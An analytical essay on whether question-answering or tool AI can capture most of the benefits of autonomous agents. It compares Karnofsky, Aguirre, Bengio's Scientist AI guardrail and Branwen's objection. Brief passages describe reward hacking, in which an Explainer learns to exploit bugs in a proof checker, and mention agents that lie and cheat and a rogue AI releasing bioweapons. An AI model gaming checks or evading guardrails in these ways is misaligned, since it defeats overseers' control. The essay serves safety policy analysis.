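# Whether Most Benefits of Advanced AI Can Be Captured Without Autonomous Agents

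## The claim, the objection and what has to be estimated

People can ask an advanced AI system questions and act on the answers themselves, or they can give it a goal and let it do the work. In drug development, for example, a model trained on known chemical structures can estimate which molecules are likely to bind to a protein involved in a disease. Chemists then decide which molecules to make, and doctors run the trials. Alternatively, a company could tell a system to find a drug for that disease. The system would choose the protein, order the compounds, read the laboratory's results, choose the next experiment and draft the application to the regulator, and people would look mainly at the final result.

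Some researchers think AI that only answers questions could deliver most of what people want from advanced AI, especially in science, medicine and forecasting. Others reply that much of the economic value comes from delegating long tasks, which a question-answering system cannot take on. The disagreement matters because the most serious warnings about AI concern systems that act on their own. If most of the benefits don't depend on such systems, people would lose little by doing without them.

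An *agent*, in this debate, is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, with little or no human approval between them. Agency comes in degrees. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats it as depending on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its "affordances", the range of actions open to it. The paper's extreme example of lacking affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be brilliant but has no way to act on the world. A *predictor* only estimates what is true or likely and returns an answer, as the molecule model does. *Tool AI* is a looser term for AI that people use for their own purposes and that does not act on its own, and writers define its boundary differently. *Delegation* means giving an AI system a task of many steps and looking only at the result.

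*Reinforcement learning* is training that rewards a model for the results of its outputs. Bengio (2026), in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes how developers use it. They first train a model to imitate a very large body of human writing, images and video. Then they train it by trial and error, adjusting the network so that behavior they judge good becomes more likely. Some of this trial-and-error training rewards the model for right answers to problems with checkable solutions. Some of it, which researchers call agentic training, rewards the model for completing tasks in the outside world by using software tools or dealing with people. So a system trained with reinforcement learning may only answer questions and need not be an agent.

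### Where the claim comes from

The proposal predates today's chatbots. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity worried about superhuman AI. One of his objections in Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, was that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. He had already discussed the idea with the investor Jaan Tallinn in a conversation documented in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*.

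Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. The user is free to ignore it and still has to do the driving. He described a tool and an agent as two short programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including the alternatives and likely consequences, while the agent executes the action. Karnofsky argued that wherever a programmer can separate the calculation from what follows it, the same software can run either way, and that a very intelligent system in tool mode "could be extraordinarily useful but far more safe". His case was about safety, though, and he asserted the usefulness without trying to measure it.

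Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, makes the boldest claim about benefits. In the March 2025 version of his essay, Aguirre (2023), *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes that society refuse to build systems that are at once autonomous, general and smarter than people, and work on tools instead. A chapter on the essay's website, Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, has a heading that says Tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". Aguirre supports this mostly with examples. He argues that people have barely begun to exploit existing AI, and that many of the most capable systems, such as those that recognize speech or model scientific data, are narrow. He also argues that medicine already has biologists and chemists who want better instruments, so it doesn't need large numbers of artificial ones. He concedes that cures would come later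 without the more powerful systems, and calls this "a real cost". His proposal also allows some autonomous software, such as a bot that bids in auctions, which makes his claim easier to satisfy than one that rules out agents altogether. He was still arguing for purpose-built tools under human control in a May 2026 podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*.

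Bengio's version of the claim has become the best known. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build what he calls Scientist AI, a predictor that explains data and has no goals of its own. TIME contrasted his plan with that of the large companies, which hope to create "virtual employees" able to do practically any job, and reported him as saying that people don't need agents to reap AI's rewards and that the supposed need is a false choice. Bengio and colleagues are more careful in their technical paper, where they write that it is possible to reap "many of the benefits" of AI, not "most" or "all", without extreme risks. They grant that many of the tasks humans perform would require agency. Their central example is scientific work, where they think a system can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without any human-like agency. All of this could be true even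 if the benefits lost by forgoing agents were enormous.

### The objection

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gave the standard reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that tools will be "less intelligent, efficient, and economically valuable" than agents. The claim about intelligence rests on the idea that a system learns better when it can choose its own data and computations, and it raises a separate question about capability. The economic claim rests on Branwen's view that people want outcomes and that advice is a poor substitute. Someone who asks for a route, for example, would rather be driven to the destination.

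He adds an argument about speed. If a person who oversees a trading algorithm accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process. As the algorithm gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay. His other example is "advanced chess", in which humans play with the help of chess programs. At first, strong players chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they picked among moves that the program suggested. By around 2007, he says, human mistakes that the opposing program exploited increasingly decided games, even mistakes as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

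These effects are real, but chess and trading make the argument look stronger than it is, because in both, software can act instantly and the result is clear. When a drug trial takes four years, most of that time is spent waiting to see how the patients' illness develops, and the hour a doctor spends approving the protocol hardly matters.

Branwen's argument also falls short of refuting Aguirre. Branwen points out that an agent can always decline to act and simply answer, so with enough training to learn when to do so, it should do at least as well as a tool. But this doesn't establish how much better the agent would be. A tool that delivered 80 percent of an agent's value would be less valuable than the agent and still provide most of the benefit. His claim that agents will win in the market has the same limitation. In a competitive trade, a 5 percent advantage may be enough for agents to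 drive every tool out of business, even though the world would have lost only 5 percent of the value by having only tools.

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between the two camps. Writing about GPT-4-generation models, he argued that about 99.9 percent of the computation that makes them intelligent goes into plain prediction on fixed data, and that a little further training then turns the predictor into a chatbot or a trading agent. But he explicitly does not claim that restricting AI to tools would bring the same economic benefits, and he expects people to use AI that drives cars, writes code and executes trades. On his view, a predictor can hold almost all of the intelligence, while much of the economic benefit still depends on agents. Showing that a predictor can be as capable as an agent therefore doesn't show that it can be as useful.

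### What "most of the benefits" could mean

Let A be the benefit with agents and R the benefit under some restriction, both measured over the same period and against the same world without advanced AI. The forgone benefit is A − R. The claim that a restriction keeps "most" of the benefits means that R is more than half of A.

A restriction on AI could preserve most of the benefits and still forgo a very large amount. Bengio and colleagues cite a speculative estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would have a present value of around 10 quadrillion dollars, which they mention to explain why companies are racing. If that estimate were right, a restriction that kept 90 percent of the value would still forgo a quadrillion dollars, which is several years of present world output.

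The larger problem is that A and R have no agreed unit. At a conference that BetaKit covered in *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*, Bengio said that developers should prioritize safety and "beneficial scientific advances" over replacing jobs. Branwen's examples are trading profits, won games and errands that people no longer have to run. Because they count different benefits, both men can be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI with agents would bring a country health gains worth 100 and cheaper office work worth 300, and that a restriction would keep 80 percent of the health gains but only 30 percent of the office gains. The restriction would then keep 80 plus 90, or 170 out of 400, which is less than half of the total even though it includes most of the health gains.

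Money earned is a particularly misleading measure of benefit. Revenue is what customers pay the seller, while value to users is what the product is worth to them beyond the price. That value can be large even when revenue is zero. A free answer that sends someone to a doctor in time is worth a great deal to that person but adds almost nothing to GDP, the market value of what an economy produces in a year. The gain to society also includes effects on everyone else. When one trading firm acts a few microseconds before another, much of its profit is money the slower firm would have made. Aguirre's chapter on Keep the Future Human also cites feeds that earn advertising money by capturing attention to no good purpose, and automation that makes goods cheaper for buyers but lowers the value of some people's labor.

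The "virtual employee" shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose an agent takes over work worth $60,000 a year, the employer pays $50,000 a year for the agent, and the computing uses $10,000 of resources. If the displaced worker soon does equally valuable work elsewhere, society is $50,000 a year better off, but if she finds no work, society is $10,000 a year worse off, leaving aside what her free time is worth to her. The seller's revenue is $50,000 in both cases, so revenue forecasts for agents can't be used to distinguish them.

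Good predictions don't by themselves produce a benefit either, which weakens the case for tools. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) reports an MIT study of radiologists who worked with an AI diagnostic tool called CheXpert. The tool alone was more accurate than two-thirds of the radiologists, yet their diagnoses became less accurate when they used it. One experiment on one task can't show that this is usual, but it does show that we can't determine R from a model's test scores alone.

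The share of benefits captured also depends on the period counted. If agents would produce a cure in year three and tools would produce it in year six, a five-year count gives agents two years of the cure and tools none, so the restriction loses the whole benefit. Over fifty years, agents give 47 years of the cure and tools give 44, so the restriction keeps about 94 percent. Aguirre relies on this when he argues that society can wait and almost everyone will still benefit, the exception being people who die in years four, five and six. But his argument assumes that a restriction only delays benefits. If it permanently slows growth, the proportional loss increases over longer periods. An economy that grows at 2.5 percent a year instead of 3 is about 2 percent smaller after five years and about 22 percent smaller after fifty.

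Lastly, a benefit can be gross or net of the dangers. Bengio told TIME that a cure for cancer would not be "worth it" if another version of the same AI went rogue and released bioweapons that killed billions. He was judging net benefit and accepting, at least for the sake of argument, that the agent would find the cure. The forgone benefit is a gross figure. It includes ordinary drawbacks on each side, such as botched tasks and hours of checking, but excludes the risk of catastrophe, which a government would then have to weigh against it. People's estimates of the forgone benefit therefore don't determine whether they favor a restriction.

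R also depends on how people use the resources that a restriction frees. In a CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers"*, Bengio complained that most computing power now goes into training future machines instead of using existing ones to benefit society. If a restriction moved some of that computing power to present uses, the comparison would have to count the result toward R.

### The steps of the estimate

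The estimate has to begin with the restriction itself, since a rule that permits Aguirre's auction bot gives up fewer benefits than one under which people carry out every action. Next comes capability, because if a system that only predicts is less intelligent than an agent, R falls everywhere, in science as much as in office work. The estimate can then take scientific discovery, medicine, forecasting, and office and software work separately, and find which steps a good answer shortens and which steps somebody must still carry out. It also has to count the reviewer's time for each human check and the time the work sits idle. The last step is to add up the benefits. GDP is the most convenient common unit, but it would miss much of the value of health gains and free answers, so those need to be counted separately.

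## Fix the restriction: what counts as an agent and what stays allowed

Someone who hears "no agents" and pictures a chatbot that can't open a file will expect a much larger loss than someone who pictures today's coding tools with a time limit, even if they agree about everything AI can do. Three rules cover most of the range:

- Under an *answer-only rule*, AI may answer questions, but people carry out every action.
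- Under a *step-approval rule*, AI may act, but a person approves each action.
- Under a *bounded-delegation rule*, AI may finish limited tasks alone, but it may not have open-ended or general autonomy. A task counts as limited when a person has fixed its goal, the tools the AI may use and the point at which the work ends.

### One software fault under the three rules

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and fixing the fault takes thirty actions: opening fourteen files, running the program five times to reproduce the double charge, editing three files, running the tests six times, releasing the corrected version and checking the next day's payments. With no restriction, the owner tells an agent that customers are complaining and hears the next day that the problem is gone.

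Under the answer-only rule, an engineer describes the complaints to the model and gives it the payment code. The model replies that the shop probably resends the payment request whenever the bank is slow to respond. She makes a test server respond slowly, sees the double charge and tells the model. The model then writes a fix that adds an identification number to each payment so that the bank can discard duplicates. She pastes it in, runs the tests, copies the one failure into her next question, and repeats this until every test passes. The model has done nearly all of the diagnosis, but she has carried out all thirty actions, although a good early answer might have let her skip a few of the files.

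Under the step-approval rule, the AI opens the files, runs the program and makes the edits. It shows the engineer each action before taking it, and she approves or rejects it. She types almost nothing, but she has to stay to review each action.

Some coding tools already work roughly like this. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can require approval for file edits, commands, tests and network requests. Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, confines its work to an isolated space and has approval policies for operations that need extra permissions. But Claude Code can also let actions through automatically, and using it that way no longer follows a step-approval rule. The paper objects that these controls respond to technical risk, and asks whether they also stop the system before it commits significant money, changes a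 live service irreversibly, harms third parties or publishes factual claims. A rule that required approval only at those points would interrupt the engineer once in thirty actions, at the release, which would be much closer to delegation than to step approval.

Under the bounded-delegation rule, the engineer gives the AI a copy of the shop's code and tells it to stop when the double charge no longer occurs, or after two hours. She returns to a proposed fix and a summary, reads them, releases the fix and checks the payments the next day. The AI has carried out 28 of the 30 actions with nobody watching. The rule would bar a standing instruction such as "keep the checkout working", under which the AI would decide which faults mattered and when to change the live site.

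The answer-only rule can keep much of the benefit of automation, because an answer can be a program. The engineer could ask for a script that finds and corrects every payment request in the shop's code, and running it once might change 400 files. But if the script repeatedly calls the model and acts on its replies, she has started an agent. The rule therefore has to cover the programs people build around a model as well as the model itself.

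### The lines that Aguirre and Mitchell draw

Aguirre objects to systems that combine high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability), and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A driverless car is autonomous and skilled, but it can only drive. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at one narrow job and takes no action. Neither has all three properties, so he doesn't object to them. He warns that systems with two of the properties carry higher risk and will take major effort to manage, but he doesn't want to ban them.

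His test also allows much of what most people would call agents. His examples of Tool AI include advanced coding assistants and "competent but narrow and controllable agents", so an AI that fixed the double charge overnight would probably qualify. His position is therefore close to a bounded-delegation rule. When he writes that "we may lose surprisingly little", he is comparing a world that keeps such systems with one that goes on to build superintelligence.

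Other parts of his proposal are stricter. He wants legal caps on the computation that developers use to train and run AI, which would limit how capable even a passive system could become. He also wants any system that acts alone to come with a guarantee, meaning a number for the probability of some event and a reason to believe that number. Mathematical proof can provide such guarantees, and he says it is possible today for quite short programs and simple properties. If lawmakers demanded guarantees of that quality immediately, few coding agents would qualify, and his loose rule would work like a strict one for some years.

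He also admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. One remedy he suggests is a pure "oracle" that avoids answering action-oriented questions. Such an oracle would not answer the engineer's question "What should I change in this code?", which an ordinary answer-only rule would allow.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws the line according to how much of a program's course the model controls, using a five-level scale. The paper comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The right-hand column applies the scale to the shop.

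| Level | What the model controls | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing; the program just displays its output | Suggests a cause for the double charge |
| Router | Which prewritten path the program takes | Sends a complaint to the payments team or the delivery team |
| Tool call | Which prewritten function runs, and with what inputs | Looks up one customer's order |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, in what order, and when to stop | Searches the payment records until it finds the cause |
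| Fully autonomous agent | The whole course, including new code that it writes and runs | Writes a correction and runs it |

Mitchell and colleagues oppose only the last level and favor semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. They define a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but the scale mentions only creating and executing new code. Under the scale's wording, the AI in the bounded-delegation example is at the top level, because it wrote a correction and ran it in the tests. Under the definition, the same AI is acceptable, because the engineer confined it to a copy of the shop's code. The choice between these wordings would determine whether most coding agents are legal.

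The levels also don't match the three rules. A multi-step agent with a fixed set of functions could answer the shop's email for a month without anyone approving a message, yet Mitchell and colleagues would not count it as fully autonomous. A coding tool that asked permission before every run would still create and execute new code, even though a person could stop it at any step.

The paper concludes that full autonomy has "no clear benefit", but it bases this on a review of product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, so the conclusion matters less for the estimate than a measured result would. The same review lists assistance and efficiency among the benefits that may grow as autonomy rises. At most, the paper suggests that moving from the fourth level of autonomy to the fifth adds little, which is no reason to think that agents in general add little.

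### How a predictor becomes an agent

A *scaffold* is ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and may pass the model's outputs to other software. With a short scaffold, a predictor can fix the shop's fault. The code gives the predictor the payment program, a record of everything tried so far and several possible next commands. For each command, it asks the predictor for the probability that the double charge will be gone within ten more commands if that one runs next. The predictor might give 60 percent for reading the bank's error log and 20 percent for restarting the server. The code runs the command with the highest probability, adds the result to the record and repeats the process until the tests pass.

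The predictor only estimates probabilities, as it would for a person, but the whole system is an agent because it pursues a goal through a series of actions without approval. The code supplies the goal in the question it keeps sending and makes the choice by picking the highest number. Karnofsky makes the same point about two programs that share a calculation, but here code written around a finished model adds the part that acts on the result. Aguirre likewise notes that developers can turn language models into agents with "wrappers".

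A law that only required companies to build predictors might therefore forgo very little benefit. Anyone could write the scaffold, and R would fall short of A only if the predictor was less capable or the loop was slower. To restrict agents, the law would also have to specify what code may do with a predictor's answers.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, 2026) puts any agency that Scientist AI needs outside its Predictor, in explicit scaffold code that people can audit. The paper's guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". The scaffold may even take proposals from a separate, untrusted agentic model, with the Predictor estimating the risk of each one.

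That job of estimating risk makes the Predictor a guardrail. The designers describe some harmful event H in words. Before the system releases an output, the Predictor estimates the probability of H twice, supposing first that the system releases the output and then that it withholds it. The guardrail turns each probability p into log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and calculates the increase:

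Δ = max(0, logit P(H if released) − logit P(H if withheld))

If Δ is at least as large as a threshold α, the system withholds the output. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the probability of H from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent, Δ is about 0.69, so the system would withhold the answer if α were 0.5 and release it if α were 1. The paper leaves both H and α to the designers. How much benefit is lost depends on their choices, since a lower α makes the system withhold more useful answers along with the dangerous ones.

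The formula also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious option. In the shop it may not be, because customers keep paying twice while the system withholds the correction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis, and that a system choosing actions needs a safe default.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, apply the design to almost the same task. A scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the weakness, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and the system compares these estimates with thresholds people set beforehand. It may then allow the patch, require further verification or a person's approval, or withhold the patch and switch to something safer.

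Whether this design satisfies any of the three rules depends on the scaffold. The system meets the answer-only rule if the scaffold only displays the Predictor's answers, and the step-approval rule if it sends every action to a person for approval. The patch example meets neither, because software approves the action whenever the estimates clear the thresholds, and a person sees only some cases. It could meet the bounded-delegation rule only if someone added bounds, because the guardrail limits an action's expected harm but not how broad a goal the scaffold may receive or how long it may run. With a suitable scaffold, the same Predictor could fix one fault or manage the shop indefinitely.

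"Scientist AI" therefore doesn't correspond to a single value of R in the estimate. A version that answers a scientist's questions and a version that installs patches unattended would keep very different shares of the benefits of agents, particularly because automatic checks take far less of people's time than human checks.

### Rules on training and rules on use

The strict rule in the LawZero design applies to training. Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in training reward or select the Predictor because of what happens in the world after people use its answers. This rules out, for instance, rewarding a model for completing a customer's booking. The Predictor may still learn to forecast such consequences. It can estimate that a patch will stop the double charges, but its training must not favor it for causing that result.

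A company could obey LawZero's rule on training and then place the Predictor in a scaffold that runs a website unattended. Another company could take a model trained by rewarding it for completing tasks online, switch off its access to tools and sell it as a chatbot. The chatbot would comply with an answer-only rule but break the rule on training.

If the rule on training makes AI less capable, it reduces R in every use. A rule on use doesn't change the model's ability, and it reduces benefits mainly in tasks with many actions, such as the shop example with its thirty. Someone who supports both rules has to count both losses.

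### Loose benefits, strict safety

Naming the rules separately makes it easy to spot the common mistake of crediting one rule with the benefits of two. A campaigner might say that restricted AI could fix the shop's fault overnight while the engineer sleeps, and that it could never damage the live site by itself because a person carries out every action. The overnight repair is possible under the bounded-delegation rule and the assurance holds under the answer-only rule, but no single rule provides both.

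Readers of this literature can easily take the benefits from one system and the safety from another, even though the papers often state which system each claim covers. Aguirre claims that people would lose little in a world that still has narrow agents, but he says only that the tools in that world would not be inherently unsafe, comparing them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. Bengio and colleagues prove a result about the Predictor behind its guardrail. They leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work, and they point out that many releases, each acceptable by itself, could add up to a larger harm. A reader who counts the benefits of Lu and Bengio's patch-installing system therefore can't rely on that theorem for its safety, because the theorem covers a different system.

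Critics can make the reverse mistake by faulting a loose proposal for the drawbacks of a strict one. Branwen's argument about human delay in trading counts against a rule that humans approve each step, but not against Aguirre's proposal, which would probably let a narrow trading program run by itself.

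## Check whether a system that only predicts can be as capable

LawZero's rule on training would reduce every benefit, from drug discovery to office work, if it made the model less capable. The question is whether a system that never learns from the results of its own actions ends up knowing less or reasoning worse.

### Branwen's argument that agents learn more

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* starts from the fact that some examples teach a learner much more than others. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would learn almost nothing from another dog but a good deal from a second cat. A learner that can request the examples it is least sure about therefore needs fewer examples than one that takes whatever it is given.

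Choosing each test based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a chemical kills cells above some concentration, and a laboratory wants to locate that threshold to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing concentrations at random would take about a thousand tests. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time takes ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. Branwen cites a similar theoretical result, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error rate ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). He says that this result comes from a toy problem. Real measurements are also noisier than those in the chemical example.

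He then applies the same reasoning to computation. A network can spend more steps on the hard part of a question and fewer on the easy part, and software can test many network designs and keep the best one.

The last step concerns examples that don't exist until somebody acts. A record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a model trained on it could hardly learn to grip. An agent can try its best guess, observe the result and try a better one. Records of experts at work have a similar gap, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and the records therefore don't show the consequences. The strongest case is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. Playing against itself then raised it from professional to superhuman level and produced positions that never occurred in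 the human games.

Most of these techniques don't require an agent in the sense that matters here. Branwen counts almost any choice as an action, including which words in a sentence a network weighs most heavily. Today's predictors already weigh words this way, and nobody proposes to forbid it. Developers can also search automatically for better network designs while building a predictor. The robot arm and AlphaGo are different because those systems learn from the results of their own actions, and the argument depends mainly on these two examples.

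Branwen calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and concedes that it can need much more computation. But he claims that it performs better in the end, and that its lead probably grows as hardware and datasets grow and the tasks get harder.

### Barak's reply and its limits

Barak bases his reply on his estimate that training on plain prediction with fixed data takes about 99.9 percent of the computation. He compares this training to building a forklift that does the heavy lifting, and what follows to adding a light adapter. He concludes that tools and agents specialize more than they compete.

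The share of computation doesn't determine the share of ability, though. An adapter that used a thousandth of the computation could still turn a model that usually gets a hard problem wrong into one that usually gets it right. Barak was also describing models from before developers put much effort into rewarding right answers to checkable problems.

Fixed data may also run short. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that developers may get past a shortage of high-quality data fairly smoothly by training models on data that the models generate through interaction, in simulation and in the real world. If so, Branwen's argument becomes stronger over time, because a system that can't act has fewer ways to get new data.

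Barak's point still implies a minimum level of ability for the predictor. Bengio agrees that models see most of their data about the world during the first stage of training, and says they finish it with more encyclopedic knowledge than any one person. A ban on rewarding actions would not affect that stage. It is unclear how much of the ability that models gain afterwards a predictor could gain in some other way.

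### How Scientist AI would learn

In the first stage of ordinary training, a model learns to continue a text as its human author would, so it picks up the author's mistakes and aims along with the facts. Bengio and colleagues propose first converting the text into statements that are either true or false. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. This would become a statement that the society's FAQ made the claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that have been run, and proven statements enter the data as plain facts. The paper describes what this conversion must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it.

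The Predictor then learns to answer questions of the form "How likely is y, given x?" Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement should have once all the data have been taken into account. For a hypothesis h, the rule is

P(h | data) ∝ P(h) × P(data | h)

The first factor is the prior, the probability of h before any data, which in this design favors simpler explanations. The second is the probability of the data if h is true. Nobody can compute the resulting probability exactly for every statement a language can express, so the Predictor is a neural network that approximates it.

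A second component, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses for the Predictor to judge. Suppose ten doctors have written that a drug causes headaches. The Explainer must propose "the drug causes headaches" as one possible explanation of what they wrote, and it may add others, such as that all ten relied on the same faulty report. Training favors probabilities that make sense of the records as a whole. This could let the system learn about facts that nobody measured directly, which matters because most text outside mathematics and formal science consists of claims.

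The Explainer also helps answer questions. Suppose the Predictor at first gives a mathematical conjecture a 60 percent chance of being true. The Explainer then proposes a five-step proof, and the Predictor gives each step a 99 percent chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The probability that all five steps are right is 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent, so the conjecture is at least that likely to be true. This resembles the private reasoning that today's models produce before they answer, except that each step has its own probability estimate.

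The training objective is minimized only when the Predictor's answers match the posterior. LawZero's training rule keeps the effects of those answers out of the current training run. Effects observed later may be added, as ordinary records, to a larger dataset for a later run.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a Predictor close to its target would lose no fundamental expressive power compared with an ordinary language model that uses the same kind of network, the same data and the same computation. They reason that the conversion adds information to the text and removes none, so one could still recover ordinary text prediction by asking how likely each possible next word is. They call this an engineering requirement and say they haven't verified it.

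Even if the claim is right, it implies equality only with a model that has finished the first stage of training, without any ability that reinforcement learning adds afterwards. The paper's accuracy results are also limited, because they concern how closely the Predictor approaches the posterior as computation increases, and the posterior itself can be uninformative. If the data contain no information about a new material, the system's answer about it should be vague. To do better, the system needs new data, and somebody has to decide which data to collect.

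### Choosing experiments without carrying them out

A Predictor can help choose which experiment to run. One standard method is to calculate each experiment's expected information gain, which is how much its result should reduce uncertainty on average.

Suppose a cancer drug has stopped killing a line of cells. The Predictor gives a probability of 50 percent to the explanation that the cells pump the drug out, 25 percent to a mutation in the protein that the drug attacks, and 25 percent to the drug having broken down in storage. Entropy measures the uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

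H = −Σ p log₂ p = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits

The laboratory could block the pumps and see whether the drug works again. If the test is reliable, there is a 50 percent chance that the drug works, which would leave no uncertainty about the explanation. Otherwise two equally likely explanations remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The test therefore leaves 0.5 bits on average, down from 1.5, for an expected gain of 1 bit.

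It could also sequence the gene for the protein. There is a 25 percent chance of finding a mutation, which would leave 0 bits of uncertainty. If there is no mutation, the probability of the pump explanation rises to two-thirds and that of the storage explanation to one-third, which leaves 0.92 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.69 bits, so the expected gain is 0.81 bits. The pump test is more informative, but if it costs $1,000 and sequencing costs $200, sequencing gives about four times as much information per dollar.

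Ordinary code can do this arithmetic using the Predictor's probabilities. A chemist runs the chosen test, and the result goes into the data. Nothing in this process rewards the Predictor for what the laboratory does. The method therefore provides much of the advantage of choosing one's own data, including the reduction from a thousand tests to ten.

This calculation has two weaknesses. First, it can only rank explanations and experiments that a person or the Explainer has listed. If the real cause is an unlisted one, such as a contaminated batch of cells, both tests could come back negative and leave the Predictor giving a probability near 100% that the drug broke down in storage. Second, the method as described considers only one experiment at a time. The laboratory might learn nothing from breeding a new cell line, yet need that cell line for the next five experiments. Code can evaluate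 whole sequences of experiments, but ten candidates make 100,000 possible sequences of five, and the Predictor would have to forecast the results of each. Branwen makes a related point in favor of agents, which can return to a promising sequence and explore it further, whereas a fixed dataset might contain it once or never.

The method also raises a safety issue. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the data to steer the Predictor's behavior, and they do not analyze deliberate attacks of this sort. Choosing experiments by information gain seems compatible with the assumption, since the criterion rewards only learning. But once the Predictor's own estimates determine what goes into its next dataset, developers would have to check that the assumption still holds.

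### What the gains since 2024 can show

AlphaGo is clear evidence that a system can become more capable by learning from its own actions, because its developers added self-play to a program that had already learned from human games. The evidence for language models is less direct. Bengio writes that reinforcement learning on checkable problems teaches a model to produce a private chain of thought, which helps it reach the right answer. Developers have relied heavily on such training since 2024, and test scores have risen. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that Bengio chairs, as finding that performance on many tests has improved at an accelerating rate in recent years, with some scores nearing the maximum.

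The causes are hard to separate because everything else was growing too. By their estimate, each year hardware gets about 1.5 times better per dollar, spending on it grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms need about a third as much computation for the same result. Multiplied together and rounded down, these give a tenfold increase in effective computation each year, or a hundredfold increase over two years. Some of the algorithmic gain may come from reinforcement learning, which makes the causes even harder to separate.

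Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes a capability index that combines many tests into one score, and a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. Scores on both can show when models improved, but not how much a predictor with the same computation would have gained, because the newest models differ from older ones in size and data as well as in the new training.

A direct test would take three copies of one pretrained language model and train each further with the same amount of computation. One copy would train on more text, another on rewards for correct answers, and the third on the Scientist AI objective. Comparing the rewarded copy with the text copy would show how much capability rewards add, and comparing it with the Scientist AI copy would show how much is lost by restricting the model to prediction. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language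 model with their objective as an experiment, though they don't want to build the real Predictor that way.

Agents are likely to have the largest learning advantage over systems that only predict where real interactions are fast and hard to simulate, as when a system negotiates by email or works through thousands of different websites. The advantage is probably smaller in areas like Go, where self-play worked because a computer can play a whole game quickly and the rules determine who won. Mathematical proofs and much software can also be checked quickly by computer, so a predictor could get the same kind of data without acting in the outside world. Agents can't learn quickly from clinical trials either, because a trial takes years whether an agent or a doctor proposed it.

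### Whether the rule bars a reward for a correct proof

This argument depends on whether LawZero's rule allows a predictor to learn from checked proofs. Bengio and colleagues describe the rule as barring signals based on the effects of using the Predictor's answers, whether those effects have happened, are forecast or are merely wanted. A proof checker is a program that inspects each step of a proof. Its verdict depends only on the text, so it would be the same if nobody ever read the proof. Read literally, the rule doesn't bar rewarding the Predictor for proofs that pass.

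The Predictor may not need such a reward. Software could generate attempted proofs, run the checker on them, and add the verified ones to the data as proven statements. The Predictor would then learn from these as it does from any other fact. The Explainer would have most of the skill of finding proofs, since it makes the proposals.

AlphaGo's self-play could work similarly. A program plays a batch of games and records who won, and the record counts as the output of a program that has run. Developers freeze the record and train the Predictor on it, and the program then uses the Predictor's estimates to play a better batch. How much slower this would be than ordinary self-play depends on how often the developers could freeze the data and retrain.

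A stricter reading is defensible. Bengio lists training on checkable problems as one of three kinds of reinforcement learning, and writes that systems trained by rewards later continue to behave as if the rewards were still coming. He calls such systems goal-seeking. An Explainer trained on the checker's verdicts would get better at producing whatever the checker accepts, including answers that exploit a bug in the checker. This is less worrying in the Scientist AI design than in an agent, because the Predictor judges the Explainer's proposals and gets no reward for persuading anyone. But this protection works only as long as developers keep the Predictor and the Explainer separate in training.

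Other kinds of reward are easier to classify. Bengio and colleagues object to training on human approval because it rewards an answer for its effect on the rater. A reward for code that passes a fixed set of tests on a sealed computer is close to a reward for a proof. The rule would apply if the model could edit the tests, or if the reward depended on whether customers bought more. Much of today's training on software tasks probably falls between these cases, and developers would have to redesign it before using it.

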